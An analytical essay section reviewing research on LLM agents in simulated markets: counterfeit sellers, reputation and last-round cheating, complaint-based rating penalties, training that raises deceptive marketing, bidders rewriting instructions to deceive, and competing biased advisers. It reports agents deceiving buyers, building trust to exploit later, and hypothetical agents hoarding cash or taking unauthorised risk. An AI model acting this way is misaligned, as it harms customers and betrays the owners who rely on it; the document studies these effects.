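The main experiment in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* compared a market that had only ratings with one that also allowed guarantees. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds, and the researchers ran each version five times. They told sellers to maximise profit and let them decide whether to deceive. The table gives averages per run.

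| | Ratings only | Ratings and guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 357 | 462 |
| Low-quality units sold as high quality | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |

The share of sales that were counterfeit fell from about 13% to 3%, and both sides earned more because sellers made more high-quality goods.

The guarantee may not have worked as the theory describes. The reported totals add up only if no seller lost a stake. For example, the researchers report $84 in dishonest profit in the guarantee market, which is 14 counterfeits at the full $6 each. Either sellers offered no guarantee on their counterfeits or buyers did not challenge them, so the experiment does not show that buyers will check.

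Buyers also bought every unit for sale in every version, with or without a guarantee, so a seller could have cheated without offering a guarantee and lost no sales. But the sellers' instructions warned that goods might go unsold and that better ratings might attract buyers. Sellers may therefore have become more honest because of how they read these instructions, rather than because cheating lost them sales.

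The researchers then pressured the sellers with messages about higher platform fees, a price war or an overdue loan, and let the sellers write to one another. Compared with a ratings-only market, guarantees cut the number of counterfeits from 7.4 to 0 under the fee message and from 9.6 to 1.0 under the loan message, but only from 9.8 to 8.0 under the price-war message. The researchers suggest that a price war weakens the guarantee by reducing the profit on honest sales, but the platform still fixed all prices, so the message did not change that profit. Results also varied so much between runs that the price-war figures are weak evidence either way. All three ratings-only figures are far below the 45.8 counterfeits in the main experiment, which suggests that the set-up matters about as much as the guarantee.

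GPT-4o dates from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a newer model. The closest newer evidence comes from Erlei and Meub's GPT-5.1 markets, where participation was full under liability. Liability bound the experts automatically, so that result also doesn't show whether agents would pay to check.

### A record worth protecting

A seller that offers no guarantee still has its future business to lose. Suppose buyers never deal again with a seller that has cheated once. With the payoffs above, honesty earns $4 a round, while cheating earns $6 once and nothing afterwards. If the chance of another round is always δ, honesty is worth

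4 + 4δ + 4δ² + … = 4 / (1 − δ)

which is at least 6 when δ is at least 1/3. Above that, even a seller that cares only about money behaves well.

Reputation is less convincing as proof of good faith when the last round is known. Erlei and Meub explain that in their 16-round markets, a selfish expert will cheat in the last round, so consumers expect it and disregard the expert's reputation. The expert then has no reputation to protect in round 15 and cheats there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

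In 1982 Kreps and Wilson, and separately Milgrom and Roberts, showed that a small doubt about the seller's type can prevent this collapse. Suppose buyers think a seller has probability x of being the type that never cheats. A buyer gains $4 from an honest sale and loses $4 from a deceptive one, so in the last round she buys only if x is at least 1/2. With two rounds left, a misaligned seller has some reason to be honest, so an x of 1/4 is enough. The minimum x halves with each additional round, so at the start of a ten-round market it is about one in a thousand.

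If buyers think 90% of sellers are honest, the misaligned ones behave perfectly for nine rounds and cheat in the tenth, which is the last-mile betrayal described earlier. Buyers learn nothing from the nine good rounds, because both types of seller behave the same way in them. If buyers think only 10% are honest, the misaligned sellers behave for six rounds and begin to cheat at random in the seventh. From the eighth round on, buyers sometimes refuse to trade even with a seller who has a clean record.

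Sobel applied similar reasoning in 1985 to advisers of unknown loyalty. A hostile adviser may give accurate advice on small matters so that its client will believe it on a large one.

### What models do in the last round

Every TruthMarketTwin seller stated a plan to cheat at the end, but only in answer to a hypothetical question. In every round, the researchers asked each seller to imagine that the market was about to close and delete its reputation. The seller could answer only that it would switch to low quality or stay honest. In the ratings-only market of the main experiment, output of low-quality goods, including honestly described ones, peaked at 48 units in the first round and then stayed between 10 and 13. The sellers' written reasoning turned more to deception in rounds 8 to 10, but the output figures do not show mass fraud at the end.

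*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in games with a real last round. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round 9 and never in round 10, much as the reputation theory predicts. Claude Opus 4.6 started near 100% and still cooperated 57% of the time in round 10, while GPT-5 Nano stayed below 3% throughout. People usually cooperate between 10% and 20% of the time in the last round. The models were not given a hidden objective, and the results don't show whether Claude values cooperation for its own sake or just doesn't reason backwards from the end.

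Gemini's partners could have predicted its behavior in round 10 better from knowing which model they faced than from its conduct in the first nine rounds. But that knowledge goes out of date. Cooperation among OpenAI's smallest models fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while cooperation among Google's Flash models rose from 8% to 57% over several generations. If an owner upgrades the model behind an account and keeps the account's ratings, buyers are relying on a different model's record.

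A trader has no reason to protect a good record unless it attracts business. *CoopEval* (2026) found that reputation sustained cooperation among language-model agents significantly less well than repeated dealings with the same partner. The agents punished bad records, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against agents that had just defected. But they cooperated less with agents that had just cooperated than with agents that had no history.

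### Ratings when nobody learns the truth

Platforms often cannot find out whether a seller's description was true. They see only complaints, and some satisfied customers complain by mistake. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* proposes a rating penalty for this situation:

penalty = c × (1 + λ × rating) × (complaint rate − tolerance)

The penalty is zero while complaints stay below the tolerance, and c sets its overall strength. In the main set-up, about 5% of satisfied customers complain and the tolerance is 7.5%, so an honest seller normally loses nothing. Ratings run from 0 to 1, and the researchers set λ at about 3.6, which makes the penalty for the same excess complaints 4.6 times as large at a perfect rating as at zero. Their reason is that buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely, so each lie leads to fewer complaints. This also increases the penalty for building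 up trust and then exploiting it.

They tested the penalty on competing agents that wrote listings for real products. The agents ran on Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all fairly old models. Competition gave the agents a reason to lie, and 63% to 80% of the product features they added were false, even though their instructions told them to be honest. Honest sellers kept all their sales under the penalty but lost 4% to 11% of theirs under the alternatives.

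The penalty alone barely changed what the lying agents wrote. It protected buyers by sending those agents fewer customers. The agents lied less only when, after a fall in their rating, they also received a short reminder to reconsider whatever might have caused it. The reminder did not mention honesty. When a version of it stayed in the agent's memory, the share of false features fell by about 60 percentage points for Gemma and Llama, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A more general note sent at the same moments had almost no effect. These agents needed a reminder to work out why they were losing sales, which economic theory assumes traders do on their own. A saboteur that does not care about sales would presumably ignore such a reminder.

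The tolerance leaves a careful liar some room. If 30% of misled buyers complain, a seller can mislead one buyer in ten and stay exactly at 7.5%:

0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 5% = 7.5%

When the researchers told agents to exploit this, the agents did so far too much, and their ratings collapsed. An agent that calculated better would not make that mistake. The design also fails when misled buyers complain hardly more often than satisfied ones, as may happen with customers of a dishonest garage.

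### A patient trader can pay for any proof

A misaligned trader that is patient enough can pay for any proof that honest traders can afford. In the audit example, it loses $2 per audited sale, or $200 over 100 sales. That is worthwhile if those sales win it a large order on which it can make an extra $2,000 by cheating. Guarantees cost it even less. It can honour them on 100 small sales, earning the same $4 each time as an honest seller, and then cheat on the large order without offering a guarantee.

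The buyer can set the stake she requires from the seller according to the objective she fears and what a seller with that objective could gain from the deal. At TruthMarketTwin's prices, cheating on an order for 1,000 high-quality items earns $2,000 more than filling it honestly. If half of such frauds lead to a successful challenge, the stake has to exceed $4,000, however good the seller's record is. With that much at stake, a seller that wants money will deliver whether or not it is honest, so the buyer does not need to know which it is.

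Deterring a trader that wants something other than money takes a different stake. Suppose the trader values each dollar the buyer loses as much as a dollar of its own profit. An honest sale is worth nothing to it, because the buyer's $4 gain cancels out its $4 profit. An unchallenged fraud is worth 10 to it, and a successfully challenged one is worth −5, since the compensated buyer ends up $3 ahead. An $8 stake deters this trader only if buyers challenge more than two thirds of its frauds, compared with more than a quarter for a seller that wants only money. If buyers challenge only a quarter, the stake has to exceed $20.50 per item.

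Higher stakes also cost honest sellers more if the checks make mistakes. If honest sellers wrongly lose the stake on 2% of their sales, an $8 stake costs them an average of $0.16 per sale and a $20.50 stake costs them $0.41, out of a $4 profit. If the stake is high enough, honest sellers will start to leave. Stakes also don't deter a trader that doesn't value money.

The buyer can limit her losses to that trader by splitting the 1,000-item order into ten deliveries and inspecting each one before she pays for the next. A fraud can then cost her at most $400 instead of $4,000, whatever the seller's objective.

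## Whether competition removes misaligned traders

A buyer who splits her order limits her own losses, but the misaligned trader stays in business. Many economists have expected competition to remove such traders. Alchian argued in 1950 that firms that make money survive, whether or not anyone at those firms knows why they are profitable. Friedman concluded in 1953 that economists may treat firms as if they maximised profit, because those that don't will lose their resources to those that do.

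The argument that competition removes misaligned traders depends on three premises: the misalignment costs the trader money, its losses shrink its share of the business, and nobody refills its account.

### How fast the deal-loving agent loses ground

Suppose two furniture makers put all their money into desks each season, at $10 a desk, and sell every one. As in the earlier example of even splits, the ordinary agent gets $15 a desk and the deal-loving agent gets $13, so the first business grows by 50% a season and the second by 30%. If they start with equal capital, the second business's share of their combined capital falls from half to 19% in ten seasons.

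The deal-lover still makes a profit every season, so it never has to close. Alchian pointed out that a firm needs positive profits to survive, not the highest possible ones. The deal-lover would close only if competition pushed prices down far enough. A $4 drop, for example, would leave the ordinary agent with a profit of $1 a desk and the deal-lover with a loss of $1.

The result also depends on what the owners do with the money. If the ordinary agent's owner takes out two fifths of her profit to live on, her business also grows by only 30%, and the deal-lover keeps its half indefinitely. A large firm may also use profits from another line of business to cover an agent's losses, and investors may cover them for years if they mistake high sales for success.

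Some misalignments don't cost the owner anything. The volume-seeking agent in the output market earned its owner more than an ordinary agent would have, once its rival knew about its objective.

Even if a misaligned AI agent bankrupts the business using it, others can still buy the same model. The misaligned tendency disappears only if owners trace their losses to the model and replace it. In Project Deal, people whose weaker agents got them worse deals did not seem to notice.

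### Firms that maximise profit and still fail

Even a firm that serves its owners perfectly may not last. In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) studied an entrepreneur who raises money for a risky business. They proved that an entrepreneur who maximises the expected value of all dividends, counting later ones for less, is certain to fail eventually. Many other policies also attract investors and give the firm some chance of surviving forever.

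The reason is that such a firm pays out whatever it holds above a certain reserve, since its owners prefer money now to money later. Suppose the reserve covers five bad years in a row, and one year in four is bad. The chance that any particular six years are all bad is about one in 4,000, but the reserve never grows, so a run of six bad years will eventually exhaust it.

Eventually, most of the surviving firms would be ones that did not maximise value for their owners. For example, an agent that secretly cared about staying in business might hoard cash its owner wanted paid out, and this misaligned behaviour would help it survive.

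### When markets favour accurate beliefs

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, asked which traders keep their wealth in the long run. Their clearest answer is for complete markets, in which traders can bet on or insure against every possible event. There, only patience and beliefs matter. In the simplest case, where the odds are the same every period, each trader has a score:

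ln β − Σ p ln(p / b)

Here β is the weight the trader gives to the next period compared with the current one, p is the true probability of each event, and b is the probability the trader assigns to it. The sum is zero if the trader's beliefs are accurate and positive otherwise. A trader whose score is below another trader's eventually loses its entire share.

Suppose demand for desks is high in half of all seasons. One dealer knows this, while her rival thinks demand is high 60% of the time, and both divide their bets in proportion to their beliefs. A season of high demand multiplies her wealth relative to his by 0.5/0.6, and a season of low demand multiplies it by 0.5/0.4. After one season of each, her wealth has grown by 4.2% relative to his. If they start with equal wealth, his share of their combined wealth will typically have fallen to about 11.5% after 100 seasons.

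If she also spends 5% of her wealth each season and he spends only 2%, saving more outweighs his mistake. She falls behind by about 2% every two seasons, and after 100 seasons she typically holds only a quarter of their combined wealth.

Willingness to take risks does not affect survival in this setting, but a taste for closing deals should. An agent that acts as though every sale were worth an extra $4 makes the same trades as one that wrongly believes this, so it should lose wealth in the same way.

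Blume and Easley also show that these conclusions can fail when markets are incomplete. If nobody offers bets on the demand for desks, the rival's error may cost him nothing. An error can even help, because a trader who wrongly expects hard times may save more and end up richer. No ordinary market for goods is close to complete, so the theorem gives little assurance about the furniture maker's agent. In a later paper on asset prices, Blume and Easley add that the earlier conditions for survival are necessary but not sufficient.

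### How noise traders survive

In earlier work, from 1992, Blume and Easley took each trader's saving rate as given. Under that assumption, a trader with accurate beliefs can lose out to one whose mistakes happen to make its wealth grow faster. In 1991, De Long and colleagues found a similar result for the noise traders whose unpredictable moods make them risky to bet against.

Suppose deposits pay 2% a year and shares return 6% on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. In the long run, wealth grows at roughly the average return minus half its variance. A cautious investor who keeps half her money in shares earns 4% on average, and her wealth grows at about 3.5%. A noise trader who underestimates the risk puts 90% in shares and earns 5.6% on average, and his wealth grows at about 4%. If they start with the same amount, he will typically have 1.6 times as much as she does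 after a century. If he underestimated the risk so badly that he borrowed and put 160% of his wealth in shares, his wealth would grow at only 3.3% and he would fall behind.

The noise trader gains because the market pays for bearing risk, and the informed investor takes less risk than would make her wealth grow fastest. He loses this advantage in Blume and Easley's complete markets, because the informed investor also adjusts how much she saves. The 1991 model also assumes that noise traders are too few to move prices.

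An AI agent that takes more risk than its owner authorised could survive in the same way. Its owner would probably see good returns for years and have little reason to look for a problem.

### Misalignment at the customers' expense

The deal-loving agent loses ground because its own principal bears the cost. If customers bear the cost and cannot tell, competition favors the misaligned agent. Suppose a third furniture maker's agent passes off desks with weak joints as sound ones. Each desk costs $8 to make and sells for $15, so the maker's capital grows by 87.5% a season. Over ten seasons against an honest rival, its share of their combined capital rises from half to 90%.

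If buyers discover the fault and get a refund on one desk in five, the dishonest business grows at 50%, the same rate as the honest one. If they discover it more often than that, competition starts to remove the dishonest business.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training for competitive success makes language models more deceptive. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item, the model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the winning versions. In one variant, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of both versions. They instructed the models to stay truthful. The untrained models already made some false claims, so only an increase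 in false claims after training is evidence that competition induced deception.

The table shows results for text feedback. The win rate is against the untrained model, so 50% means no improvement. The other figures are the share of messages that a GPT-4o checker flagged, before and after training.

| Task and problem | Qwen win rate | Qwen flagged | Llama win rate | Llama flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
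| Sales: misrepresentation | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 53.0% | 26.7% → 29.9% | 54.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 57.5% | 1.6% → 1.9% | 52.4% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

In a typical misrepresentation, a pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Flagged messages usually became more common, but misrepresentation in sales stayed rare. The paper's abstract reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods. The Llama model with the 6.3-point gain misrepresented products only 5.7% more often than before, which is within the variation between repeated runs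 of the checker.

The results also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated audience. When they used age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, misrepresentation and populism still rose, but election disinformation did not change on average.

The results also do not show that deception won the customers. Qwen's misrepresentation rose although its sales pitches hardly improved, and Llama gained on social media while spreading less disinformation. Human raters preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, possibly for their style. Neither the simulated customers nor the raters received a product, so a false claim could not lead to a refund or a bad review.

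### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two agents bid for a client's contract in 50 scenarios. Each had a private profile of its real abilities, costs and timelines. The client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the agents said. A second GPT-4o agent knew the true profiles and counted false claims. After a session, each bidder adapted without any training, by reflecting on what had happened and rewriting its own instructions once.

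In the main condition, the researchers neither encouraged nor permitted deception. All six models won more often and became more deceptive after rewriting. GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns containing deception rose from 64% to 78%.

However, 84% to 94% of sessions already contained a falsehood before any rewriting. GPT-5's false claims increased from about 3.5 to 3.9 per session, which seems too small a change to explain an eightfold rise in wins. Permission to deceive had also led the original agents to lie more, but they did not win more. Better salesmanship may account for much of the improvement. The format may also matter, since the starting figures are identical to those the paper gives for single bids without dialogue.

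Ying and colleagues also told some agents to aim for honesty and others to aim for deception when they rewrote their instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract after honest guidance, but deceptive strategies worked better in new scenarios. When agents took a strategy from one scenario into nine new ones, Qwen won all nine with deceptive guidance and 67% with honest guidance. Agents that had not adapted won 11% to 22%.

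This comparison is imperfect because the agents guided towards honesty still deceived. About 40% of Gemini's turns were deceptive. The client also never found out whether the winner could do the work. If it had, a bidder that failed to deliver would presumably have won fewer contracts later.

### A market that paid for wrong answers

Both experiments changed how agents behave, but neither removed the unsuccessful ones. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested selection among agents in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Twenty agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, differing only in their instructions, answered arithmetic questions such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936) for 25 rounds. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one that received a reworded copy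 of the instructions used by one of the five most profitable agents.

One market fined agents 500 for each wrong answer, so an agent had to be right at least 80% of the time to break even. Average accuracy there rose from 37% to 94%. The other market did not fine wrong answers but charged agents one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote, so an agent had to keep its answers below 100 tokens to break even. Average answer length there fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%.

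Nobody planted an objective in the agents, and they did not know how the market paid, got no feedback and had no memory. Accuracy collapsed because the model needs to write out its working to answer correctly, so a market that removed long answers also removed correct ones. The surviving instructions included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". The agents were still supposed to answer arithmetic questions, but a preference for brevity would predict their behavior better than a preference for correct answers.

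Rewording alone might have changed the agents, so Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version that removed two agents at random each round. Accuracy in that version rose from 38% to 67%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Both markets ended up significantly different from this version, so selection explains the difference in accuracy.

The collapse depends on customers paying as much for wrong answers as for right ones. Anyone with a calculator could check these answers and would stop buying. The risk is greater for work that customers cannot or do not check. The agents also never traded with one another, so the experiment shows what the payment rule selected for, but not how trading partners would have responded.

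### Several misaligned advisers instead of one

Competition can also help the customer without removing anyone. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) studied a user with several advisers whose objectives all differ somewhat from hers. Their example is a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by different drug companies. Each system's objective includes both the patient's welfare and getting the doctor to prescribe its sponsor's drug.

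Suppose there are three companies and three equally common kinds of patient. Each drug is worth 10 to the kind of patient it suits best and 8 to the others. Each adviser values a prescription of its sponsor's drug at an extra 3. The doctor tries all the advisers and then relies on the one that gives her patients the best results.

If the doctor relies on an adviser that always recommends its sponsor's drug, her patients get 8.67 on average. That outcome is worth 11.67 to this adviser and 8.67 to each of the other two. If one of those two switched to fully honest advice, the doctor would choose it and her patients would get 10. The outcome would be worth 11 to the adviser that switched, because she would prescribe its sponsor's drug a third of the time. A rival might instead attract her with slightly less biased advice, but another adviser could then attract her with advice that is even less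 biased. This process stops only when she gets honest advice.

This works because the advisers' biases cancel out. The average of their three objectives is the patient's benefit plus 1, whichever drug the doctor prescribes. Collina and colleagues prove a general version for a user who picks the best single adviser. If some weighted average of the advisers' objectives comes within ε of the user's, apart from a constant, then in every Nash equilibrium

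user's result ≥ result with a perfectly aligned adviser − 2ε

On a scale from 0 to 1, a mismatch of 0.05 would leave the user at most 0.1 worse off. The proof generalises the doctor's case. If the user were any worse off, switching to perfectly aligned advice would raise the weighted average of the advisers' objectives. At least one adviser would therefore gain by switching, so this could not be an equilibrium.

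The researchers tested whether such averages exist by giving a model 100 differently worded instructions for judging ethical scenarios or rating films. The best weighted average had about half the error of the best single version on ethics and about a quarter on films. In small simulated markets of up to six advisers, the user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and often better. Programs computed the advisers' best moves in those markets, so the result does not show that language models would find those moves.

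Several of the theorem's conditions are hard to meet. Biases that all point the same way do not cancel out, so no mixture of the shopping assistants that steered richer users towards more expensive options would remove that tendency. The user also has to measure how well each adviser would serve her, which the clients in the bidding experiment could not do.

The theorem assumes that the advisers commit to a fixed way of answering, so it does not cover an adviser that behaves well during the trial and changes later. It also assumes that the advisers respond to each other's choices. Collina and colleagues give an example in which two advisers ignore each other and the user falls short of her best result, even though she combines what both tell her. The theorem also requires a single user, or users who all want the same thing.

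Competition can also eliminate the variety the theorem relies on. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* points out that a market that keeps only the most accurate trader loses whatever accuracy it could have gained from traders with opposite biases. In the market that charged for tokens, the descendants of a single original agent made up 93% of the final population on average. If two of the three drug companies' advisers went out of business, the third could go back to recommending its sponsor's drug to everyone, and the doctor's patients would get 8.67 again.
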